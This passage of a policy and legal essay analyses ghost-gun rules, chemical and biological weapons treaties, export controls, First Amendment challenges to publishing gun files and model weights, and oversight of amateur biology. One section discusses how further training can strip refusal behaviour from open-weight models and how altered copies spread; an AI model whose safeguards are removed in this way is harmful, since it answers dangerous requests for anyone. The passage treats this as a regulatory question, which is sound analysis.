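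A new court challenge succeeded in August 2026, when Reed O'Connor, the district judge who had the case after the Supreme Court sent it back, held that the rule's provisions on kits and unfinished frames violate the Second Amendment and are unconstitutionally vague. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* explains that both sides agreed *VanDerStok* had left these questions open. On vagueness, O'Connor said that ATF's eight factors are not a complete list and have no fixed weights, so applying them came down to "guesswork and intuition". The words "clearly identifiable" did not resolve the vagueness, and one of the plaintiffs, Defense Distributed (2025), had attacked them in its filings as a second source of it. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that people who print parts at home must also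 guess whether a part is subject to the rule.

To defend the rule under the Second Amendment, the government had to show that it fits a historical tradition of gun regulation. It cited colonial laws on testing barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while the 2022 rule is meant to trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them. The order protects only the Second Amendment Foundation, its members and Defense Distributed, a company better known for publishing gun files, from the rule. It covers only four of the company's products. On 23 August the administration was still deciding whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates' trust* (2026).

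The complaint about vagueness would apply to almost any test that weighs several factors. A fixed limit would be clearer but easier to avoid. If the law covered kits that take less than 30 minutes to finish, companies could sell one that takes 31. Something similar had already happened with 80 per cent receivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, ATF had not previously considered these unfinished parts complete enough to regulate. The advance rulings Sotomayor described are a reasonable compromise because they give makers a definite answer and keep the general test flexible, but they require a maker who is willing to ask.

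### What ghost-gun counts can show

Police submitted about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures the Supreme Court cited. This twelvefold rise in four years is hard to dismiss, even if part of it came from police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns. TechSpot reports that ATF estimates police recovered about 45,240 suspected privately made firearms from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021. Both sets of figures end before ATF issued its rule, so they can't show whether the rule helped.

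If ghost-gun recoveries fell after 2022, part of the fall could come from a change in classification. When a dealer puts a serial number on a kit and checks the buyer's background, the same finished pistol no longer counts as a ghost gun. That would make guns easier to trace, which is one aim of the law, but it wouldn't mean that fewer people had guns. Some would-be buyers might also turn to stolen guns or ask someone else to buy one for them, and ghost-gun figures don't include those guns.

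Police may recover a gun years after someone built it from a kit, so the count can stay high long after kit sales have fallen. The count also depends on how many guns police look for and submit for tracing.

A total that counts all ghost guns together can hide a shift from kits to printing. In the terms of the worked example, a kit and a printed frame are substitutes. The 2022 rule makes kits harder to get, but it puts no duty on a person who prints a frame at home for personal use, because the Act's duties fall on businesses. If the number of kit guns falls, the total could stay the same or fall even as printed guns spread. To detect this shift, police would need to record how each gun was made. California has started to address printing separately. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) lists a law on blocking technology in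 3D printers among those signed in September 2026.

To isolate the rule's effect, researchers could compare states that already regulated kits with states where the federal rule was the first restriction, before and after 2022. They would need figures on shootings as well as gun recoveries, since a change in the type of gun is of limited value if just as many people are shot.

### Treaties that judge materials by purpose

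Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Under the general purpose criterion, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

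The chemical treaty also covers chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment "together or separately", so a state can't escape the ban by storing shells in one building and their contents in another. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but they don't limit what it bans. Chlorine, for example, is an ordinary industrial chemical on none of the lists. Investigators from the treaty's enforcement body nevertheless concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped it on Douma in April 2018.

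A purpose rule avoids the problem of the heap because it applies whether the holder is an hour or a year from finishing the weapon. It also lets a hospital keep a toxin that would be illegal in a weapons laboratory. But someone has to prove what the holder intends. Douma gives some idea of how slow this can be, since the finding came nearly five years after the attack, even though investigators had an actual attack to examine.

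The type and quantity of material someone acquires are indirect evidence of its purpose. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could plausibly use. This gave them a reason to reject Iraq's claim that the imports were for medical testing, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having produced biological weapons agents. The inspectors could check the quantities only because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept intrusive inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

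Purpose rules can also reach too far. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a neighbour's door and car, causing a minor burn. Read literally, the law's definition of a chemical weapon covered her act, because she had intended harm with a toxic chemical. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction, and most of the justices reasoned that Congress had not meant to turn an ordinary local assault into a chemical weapons crime. The Court relied on the ordinary meaning of the weapon's name, as it did in *VanDerStok*, but in *Bond* it did so to narrow the law.

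### Export and precursor controls

Most export rules apply to a list of sensitive goods, but a catch-all rule can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be going to a weapons programme. Catch-all rules focus on what the seller knows, because companies can't investigate their customers the way weapons inspectors investigate a state. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, an exporter needs a licence if the government tells it of this danger, and must notify the government if it already knows. American rules go further by counting awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to look.

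A rule based on what the exporter knew is easier to enforce than one based on what the buyer intends. A government letter removes any doubt about what the exporter knew, and suspicious behaviour, such as a customer refusing to say what a product is for, can support a case without a confession. But sellers have an interest in not noticing warning signs, and the Islamic State's purchases of drone parts showed how suppliers can overlook them when each order looks ordinary.

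The case of the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat shows how a verdict can depend on exactly what prosecutors must prove. In the 1980s he supplied Iraq with chemicals that it used to make poison gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what the chemicals were for, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a group. The conviction came more than 15 years after the worst gas attacks, so it may have deterred other suppliers but could not protect the victims.

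The European Union controls explosives precursors by listing restricted chemicals and requiring sellers to check why business customers want them. A 2019 regulation bars the general public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, although a country may license some purchases. Businesses can still buy them, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, line of business and intended use. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. A purchase that makes little sense is enough to require a report, even without proof that the customer is planning an attack.

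Someone with a believable business can get past these questions. Before the 2011 attacks in Norway, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farming company as cover, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser in bulk. Counts of suspicious-transaction reports can't measure how often this happens, since successful deceptions produce no report. A rise in reports could mean more plots, greater vigilance by shopkeepers or more false alarms.

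### Would an open-weight model meet either test?

Many developers train their open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken or remove that behaviour. Is such a model "readily converted" into a dangerous one?

A starter gun's maker deliberately blocks the barrel, but the law disregards the blockage because an ordinary person can undo it in less than an hour. This is the best argument for disregarding a model's refusals as well. If they are as easy to remove, regulators could reasonably judge the model as though it had none. The factors in ATF's rule give this conclusion more mixed support.

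| Factor | "Buy Build Shoot" kit | Open-weight model trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 minutes in ATF's test | Varies for the first person; for others, only the time to download an altered copy |
| Expertise | No earlier experience of the kit | Some for the first person, little for those who use the copy |
| Equipment | Common tools | Substantial computing power for the largest models, much less for small ones |
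| Other parts | All in the kit | For many harms, the user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Result | A working pistol | A model that answers more requests |

The rows on time and expertise show how the test would have to change for something that people can copy. Each buyer of a gun kit has to finish a separate gun, so it makes sense to ask how hard the work is for a typical buyer. But Tse and colleagues warned that one capable person can alter a model and share the result with everyone else. For models, the question is then whether anyone likely to share the altered version could produce it.

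The last two rows are the main argument against the comparison with a kit. A finished kit is a weapon, while an altered model is usually still one component among several. The comparison is much closer when the output is itself the harm, as with sexual images of people who haven't consented, because a model without its safeguards may then be nearly the whole capability.

The Gun Control Act applies to a readily convertible object only if the object is also a "weapon". The Supreme Court noted that the Act doesn't cover industrial tools, even those that use an explosive to expel a projectile. A general-purpose model is more like such a tool than a pistol kit, because most people who download it want help with programming, writing or research, and its function as a weapon is far from obvious. It also resembles the Thompson/Center set, because the same parts have a clear lawful use. Neither comparison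 would hold for a model trained only to assist with attacks.

The AR-15 objection is even stronger for open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can train a model further, so a ready-conversion test with no other limit could cover every open-weight model above some level of ability. That would amount to a ban on releasing such models, and a legislature that wants a ban should debate it openly instead of imposing it through the definition of a weapon.

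A law could still use the idea more narrowly by requiring developers to test a model both as they release it and as others could readily modify it, without calling it a weapon. The law could also specify the tests and how much further training to assume, which would answer much of O'Connor's complaint about vagueness. Developers might then aim to pass those particular tests, as kit makers designed their products to stay just outside the law, so the regulator would need to revise the tests.

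A purpose test fits the model's ordinary users better. A hospital and a would-be poisoner could hold identical weights, and only the poisoner would be breaking the law. The rule would also cover future models without listing them. But a download from a public site has no seller to ask about the user's business or intentions, and anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Catch-all controls have the same problem because a developer who publishes weights doesn't know who will receive them. They could still apply to a company that adapts a model for a particular customer and has reason to suspect a prohibited use.

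Police and courts could apply a purpose test once they have a suspect. An altered model on a laptop proves little by itself, since researchers and hobbyists have such models too. Together with purchases of restricted chemicals and messages about a target, it could help show what the owner was planning.

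## Whether gun files and model weights can be barred from publication

A government can also act earlier, by banning the publication of a design or a model. In the United States, such a ban must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The longest legal dispute of this kind is over files for printable guns. Defense Distributed, the Texas company in the August 2026 ruling on gun kits, has been in dispute with officials over its files since 2013. Lawyers who disagree about open-weight models draw on the same earlier cases about computer code.

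### From the first takedown to New Jersey's law

In May 2013 the company posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. American rules on arms exports cover technical data as well as weapons, and the department reasoned that posting a file online counts as exporting it because foreigners can download it. The company complied. According to news reports at the time, the files were downloaded about 100,000 times in two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

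Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015 and asked to publish while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit refused, two to one, in 2016. Without deciding whether the files were speech, the majority reasoned that if the company was wrongly made to wait, it could still publish later, but if it was wrongly allowed to publish, the files would stay online for good. The same reasoning would apply to model weights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the docket on Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* shows.

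The State Department agreed in a June 2018 settlement to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its costs. The company posted the files again in late July. Several states sued, and within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the department from allowing publication. In November 2019 the judge ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, mainly because it had reversed its position without a reasoned explanation. In 2020 the government moved responsibility for most such files to the Commerce Department, which kept a licence requirement for posting files that can go straight into a printer, but this too left open whether a gun file is speech.

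New Jersey was meanwhile using state law against Defense Distributed. In July 2018 its attorney general wrote to the company and threatened to sue for negligence and public nuisance, according to Krause (2026), the later appeals-court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The company stopped offering downloads and mailed customers USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun component. The offence carries five to ten years in prison and applies even if the files are free. The company resumed online publication in 2020, but it screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and anyone outside the United States.

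There is little good evidence on how far the files spread. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that "millions of downloads" followed its publications of 2012–2013 and 2018. This figure comes from the company itself, covers other files as well as the Liberator's, doesn't separate downloads before the takedown from those after it, and can't show how many people went on to print a gun.

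### What the Third Circuit decided

The company challenged New Jersey's measures in 2018, and the courts spent years deciding whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In 2023 a district judge in New Jersey dismissed the case but offered the company a chance to add facts about its files. The company declined and appealed. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal.

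Krause distinguishes coverage from protection. If the First Amendment covers something, the government has to justify restricting it. If the justification fails, the Constitution protects it. The company had argued that the First Amendment covers all computer code. The court held that it covers some code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming coverage must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. To decide, a court looks at:

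1. the technical nature of the code, including whether it is meant for people or machines to read;
2. how people use it;
3. who is communicating, and with whom or what;
4. its purpose;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

The company lost because its complaint contained too few facts to apply this test. The complaint listed file formats without explaining which files the law banned, and some of the files, such as text files about federal gun laws, plainly fell outside the ban. It called the files an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic and political matter, but gave no facts to support that. So the court never decided whether a printable-gun file is speech, or whether New Jersey's law would still be valid if it is. The Second Amendment Foundation objects in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on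 legal technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. The objection has some merit, but the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add the missing facts.

The challengers also argued that the words "may be used" made the law too vague. The court disagreed, because a jury can determine whether a file is able to program a printer to make a gun. Six months later, a judge in Texas ruled against the ATF rule, objecting to its eight factors with no fixed weights. A law on model weights would therefore be safer from a vagueness challenge if it named a property that someone can test. But the Third Circuit's five factors for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a file have no fixed weights either, so a publisher may not know in advance whether a file is covered.

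### "Code is speech"

The company relied mainly on three older appeals decisions. Two of them, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, concerned export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. The third, *Corley*, concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. All three courts addressed the difference between source code, which people write and read, and object code, the version a machine runs.

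| Case | What someone wanted to publish | How the court treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Encryption source code | Expressive, given how cryptographers use it | The publisher won, but the court later withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code | Expressive, like all source code | The case went back to the trial court |
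| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code for unlocking DVDs | Speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other | The ban survived |
| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Printable-gun files | Depends on the five factors | The publisher lost for lack of facts |

These cases give only limited support to the claim that code is speech. In *Bernstein*, the court had evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check them. It expressed no view on object code, and its opinion has no legal force because the court agreed to rehear the case and the dispute ended before the rehearing. Under *Corley*, whether a programmer is speaking in the constitutional sense depends on the audience. A programmer who only gives a computer commands never is, one who communicates with an ordinary user sometimes is, and one who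 communicates with another programmer presumably is, even in object code.

Only *Junger* treated all source code as speech, regardless of its use. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause replies that a score has no purely functional use, while code can make a machine do something without expressing anything. Krause borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of robbing a bank, which is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank but isn't speech.

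Both *Junger* and *Corley* called for intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding standard. It requires the government to have an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression and to burden speech no more than necessary. *Corley* upheld the DVD ban because it targeted what the program did.

Blackman and Flores argue that courts should first accept that the code is speech, then consider its function when judging the government's reasons. Their argument is persuasive for code that people read. A well-designed law can pass intermediate scrutiny, as *Corley* showed, so having to justify it is a fairly small burden on the state. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a state need not offer a free-speech justification if the publisher fails to show that the code expresses something. Krause worries that a blanket rule would extend to ransomware and to defective software in products. Laws on those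 would probably survive, but courts would have to hear a constitutional defence each time.

In August 2026 the company petitioned the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the circuits and to decide whether the case should have gone back to Texas. Because of the second question, the Court could take the case without ruling on code. According to the Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, the Court requested a response anyway on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December the Court had not said whether it would take the case. According to Blackman and Flores, a federal court in Florida had already adopted the five-factor test within two weeks of the ruling and refused temporary relief to another plaintiff for lack of facts.

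### Do people express ideas through weights?

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that code counts as speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. Weights mostly serve as instructions to a machine. They aren't a means for people to exchange ideas, because even a skilled engineer can't read their meaning from a list of billions of numbers. Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights are produced by an automated process rather than written by a human.

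Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion for language models. Paradis argues that weights are data representing a huge body of human speech, and that the instructions are in the separate software that uses them. Paradis also argues that developers exercise editorial judgement when they choose which texts to include and how much each should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling aim and a law narrowly tailored to it.

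The distinction between data and instructions is technically sound, but it does little to settle whether publication can be barred, because a printable-gun file is also data that other software must process. The company's complaint described its files as "mere information stores", but the Third Circuit needed more than that description and wanted to know what people did with the files.

Rozenshtein's point that people can't read weights is stronger. Paradis answers that nobody can read the marks on a CD either. But a CD player reproduces the song a musician recorded, while a model writes new text in response to a user's prompt, including text its developer never imagined. The CD comparison works better for passages a model has memorised than for the whole model. The claim that no human writes weights has minor exceptions. For example, Tracr, a research tool DeepMind released in 2023, turns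 short programs written by people into the weights of small models.

Paradis's best argument is that developers exercise editorial judgement when they train a model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, and someone who trains and publishes a model to spread a political outlook has a good claim to be speaking. It is harder to say what idea a developer expresses with a general-purpose model that can argue any side of a question. A law against models with a tested ability to help build weapons would still leave developers free to choose a political slant. Paradis also assumes that a model trained on protein folding gets only the protection that scientific data get, so the argument does not help such models, which may matter more to biological risk.

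Some people publish weights to communicate. A researcher may want others to check a result or study how the model works, and an activist may want to protest regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to the protest, although the government could still win. Kerr's padlock example is a good reply to the broader claim that publishing weights is speech because researchers can learn from them. People can learn how a lock works by taking it apart, but selling locks isn't speech. The example is less convincing when a researcher sends colleagues a model as evidence for a claim, because the researcher is then sending it to communicate.

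The choice of test could decide such a case. Rozenshtein asks whether the expressive or functional role predominates, while Krause excludes only purely functional code. A developer who can document real scientific exchange through the weights might fail the first test but still win coverage under the second. Evidence that people inspect the weights, a use mentioned in an industry letter from Microsoft (2026), would help show expressive use, while evidence that they run the model would mostly show function. After the gun case, developers would be wise to include specific evidence of expressive use in their complaints.

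Users have interests too, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on a right to information. Rozenshtein concedes that there may be a right to use models, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. But he says most people can use a hosted model. That answer is weaker for people who can't send sensitive data to an outside company. Salib argues that rules on tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, face less demanding review. That standard seems sensible for a general-purpose model, which people use to write and learn as well as for tasks that express nothing.

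Even if courts accept that weights are speech, a law's purpose will affect whether it survives a challenge. A ban on models that criticise the government would almost certainly fail. The Lawfare article says a safety rule is different because it restricts weights for what they enable people to do. It compares such a rule to a ban on open fires during a drought, which may incidentally stop protesters from burning effigies. The comparison fits a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but it is weaker for a chatbot whose danger lies in explaining something, because a law against the explanation looks like a law about content. The article also argues that courts have long allowed limits on speech that is part of a crime or is very dangerous, but a court might well hesitate if the same explanation were available in a library.

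### Licensing with safeguards for speech

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and would still give developers some defence against arbitrary refusals if courts decide they are not.

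The Supreme Court set out the classic safeguards for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that such a board must decide quickly and must prove its case in court if it wants to stop a film, and that the court must rule promptly. For model weights, similar rules would mean published criteria, a deadline for the regulator and a prompt hearing at which the government must justify a refusal.

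A review deadline is harder to set for a model than for a film, which a censor can watch in an evening. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may take weeks, and if the deadline passes and the developer publishes the model, nobody can undo the publication. One solution is a fixed testing period that only a judge can extend, for a stated reason. A secret standard would be much harder to defend. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's AI framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, and a developer would have struggled to challenge a decision under it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight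 models.

### A lawful ban can still fail

Whether a ban is lawful and whether it works are separate questions. New Jersey's law is still in force, and because of it Defense Distributed now turns away unlicensed people in the state. But the law can't make an anonymous uploader or a foreign website do the same. It therefore hinders casual users and gives prosecutors a charge to bring, but the files remain available online.

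Governments outside the United States often have more legal freedom to restrict gun files. In 2015, the Australian state of New South Wales made unauthorised possession of digital blueprints for printing guns a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Canada passed a narrower law in 2023 that punishes people who possess such files in order to make or traffic guns, or who distribute them knowing that someone intends to use them that way. Similarly, American law already makes it a federal crime to publish instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction if the publisher intends them to be used for violence. Rules based on intent don't restrict researchers and journalists who lack that intent, but they also don't stop someone from posting a file for the whole world with no particular user in mind. Neither the Australian nor the Canadian law can erase copies held abroad.

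In the United States, evidence that a ban doesn't work can also weaken the legal case for it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction will materially reduce the harm, which is harder once copies are widely available. The trial judge in the DVD case heard this objection but issued an order anyway, partly to deter others. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a state would not have to answer the objection for purely functional code, so it could keep a publication ban that no longer protects anyone.

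A ban is most useful before anyone has published the file. But American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A legislature that wants to restrict weights will therefore have to defend a rule that applies before release, using evidence from tests instead of evidence of harm.

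## Practical skill and the oversight of amateur biology

Most of the written information in biology is already public, so a ban on publication would come too late to withhold it. Newcomers often lack practical skill, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a professional who manages laboratory risks describes picking it up "here and there" over nearly three decades. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, like a steady hand with a pipette. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of the work. Good written advice could replace much of the weak kind, but a newcomer would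 still need practice to gain the somatic kind and colleagues to provide the communal kind.

Skill and information are complements, so once the skill becomes easy to get, everything already in print becomes more useful to attackers as well as students.

### Whether skill still holds people back

The best-known argument that practical skill limits who can make biological weapons comes from studies of past weapons programmes. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, examined state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concluded that specialised knowledge was harder to get than materials, and that secrecy added to the difficulty by keeping scientists from learning from each other. One Soviet plant received written procedures and experienced staff from another and still needed years to reach large-scale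 production. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, while its later nerve gas attacks killed more than a dozen people.

In 2002, American researchers announced that they had built a virus from its published gene sequence. Kathleen Vogel found in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that the work depended on a preparation that even experienced members of the laboratory struggled to get right, and that newcomers learned by working beside them. Many commentators had taken the announcement as proof that anyone could build a virus this way.

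These histories are good evidence about large or technically ambitious projects but weaker evidence about crude attacks. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon grew bacteria in the commune's medical laboratory and used them to contaminate restaurant salad bars. The attack took only basic skills and made 751 people ill, though nobody died.

Jia and colleagues, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, build on this distinction. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills, and that people who speak of a single "barrier" confuse these skills with expert judgement. They estimate how long each takes to learn.

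| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The estimates are based on the scientists' own experience in laboratories, not on measurements of learners. Jia and colleagues also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. Many people can therefore learn the skills, but these students had teachers and working equipment, and a person working alone and in secret may not learn them as fast.

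Technology has also made some of the skill unnecessary. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. A video, for instance, can show a movement that is hard to describe in writing. Commercial kits replace steps that researchers once had to do themselves, and contract laboratories and automated "cloud laboratories" run experiments for customers who never touch the equipment. The companies that run these laboratories see what each customer orders and can refuse it, but suppliers of kits and videos have no such opportunity once the user has them.

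### Who does amateur biology

Amateur biology became an organised movement in 2008, when two enthusiasts in Boston founded the network DIYbio.org. Community laboratories followed, including Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Silicon Valley, where members share equipment and take classes. The network's directory lists 64 community laboratories and more than 30 active groups worldwide.

The most cited survey is *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, which the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published in 2013. Of its 305 respondents, only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home. The rest used shared spaces for at least some of their work, and most respondents were doing fairly basic experiments. These findings contradicted the picture of amateur biologists as secretive loners with advanced abilities.

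The survey is now old, and people chose whether to answer it. Even a perfect sample of 305 people would be too small to detect rare bad intentions reliably. If one amateur in a thousand wanted to cause harm, a random sample of that size would contain no such person about 74 per cent of the time.

### Codes, handbooks and outreach

In 2011, amateurs from Europe and North America met in London and San Francisco and drafted two codes of ethics. Both commit members to safety, openness and peaceful purposes. The European version also makes them accountable for their actions and for upholding the code. Neither code sets up a body to investigate breaches or specifies a penalty, although a community laboratory can always exclude a member. Practical guidance came later, notably the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook* (2020), which Genspace published for laboratories without their own biosafety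 officer.

The FBI built relationships with amateur biologists after a bad start. In 2004, agents investigated Steve Kurtz as a suspected bioterrorist. Kurtz was an artist in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria for an exhibition. Prosecutors eventually charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The bureau later sponsored iGEM, invited amateur biologists from several countries to a meeting in California in 2012, and gave community laboratories a local agent to call with concerns. These contacts cost little and make members more likely to report a concern, but agents learn only what members notice and choose to pass on.

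### Licences, labels and the American gap

Germany regulates genetic engineering itself, which its Genetic Engineering Act allows only in registered or licensed facilities with a qualified person in charge. Editing the genes of bacteria in a kitchen is therefore illegal even if the bacteria are harmless. In 2017 the federal authority responsible warned buyers of home gene-editing kits that they could be fined up to €50,000. That spring, Bavarian inspectors found disease-causing bacteria in kits from a Californian company, and Germany stopped their import. European health officials judged the risk to users to be low, but official inspection still had an advantage over voluntary codes here, because buyers could not easily have discovered the contamination themselves.

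California passed a much lighter law in 2019, after several "biohackers" injected themselves with home-made gene therapies in public. Companies that sell gene-therapy kits must state on the website and package that the kit is not for self-administration. The law addresses the danger to the buyer but doesn't restrict who may buy a kit or what else they do with it.

The main federal biosafety rules for genetic engineering, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, bind only institutions that receive NIH money for such research. A university that receives this money must have a committee that reviews experiments, while privately funded laboratories, including amateur ones, can choose whether to follow the guidelines. The law on listed pathogens and toxins applies to everyone, as do ordinary rules on waste and workplace safety. This leaves a gap in oversight for privately funded work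 with organisms that can cause disease but aren't on the list.

### Reedley as a test

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory belonging to Prestige Biotech, a company whose predecessor had sold pregnancy and Covid tests. In 2023, inspectors found about 1,000 laboratory mice and containers labelled with the names of at least 20 potentially infectious agents. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no sign of pathogens on the restricted list. A congressional committee later criticised the agency for relying on labels and refusing to test samples, some of which had no readable label.

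Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the company, with distributing misbranded medical tests and making false statements to regulators. Neither charge was for keeping infectious material in a warehouse, which is good evidence that the gap is real.

But Reedley was a business, not a group of amateurs, so it doesn't count against the community laboratories. It also shows the limits of licensing, because California already required licences for some of this work and the company didn't apply. A German-style law would have made the operation plainly illegal and given inspectors clearer powers once they were inside, but discovering it would still have depended on someone noticing the hose.

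In early 2026, police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas that news reports linked to Zhu and found what they suspected was another unlicensed laboratory. An executive order of May 2025 had already directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for risky biological research done without federal money, and to propose legislation where the government lacked authority. The order did not itself require private laboratories to register.

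### What self-governance can detect

People who share a laboratory notice when a member leaves waste lying around, orders strange supplies or won't explain a project, and an experienced colleague can correct a careless beginner long before an official would hear of it. This informal oversight is valuable because most accidents come from carelessness. Heavy regulation could remove it by driving people to work at home instead.

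Self-governance by community laboratories misses people who never join one, those who leave after someone challenges them, and those who know enough to make a project look ordinary. The laboratories also teach practical skills, the lack of which may be holding an attacker back. But other people there can see the work, so they are a poor place to prepare a crime.

No known outbreak has come from an amateur laboratory, as supporters often point out. This is reassuring about common accidents, but it is weak evidence about rare and serious misuse. If such incidents happen at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in the 18 years since 2008 is e^(−18r), which falls below 5 per cent only when r exceeds about 0.17. The record is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one incident every six years. It also reflects the skills and tools of that period, so it would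 be a poor guide if help from AI changed what amateurs can do.

### Testing whether AI supplies the missing skill

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems (METR, 2026). It remained unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything new in the lab.

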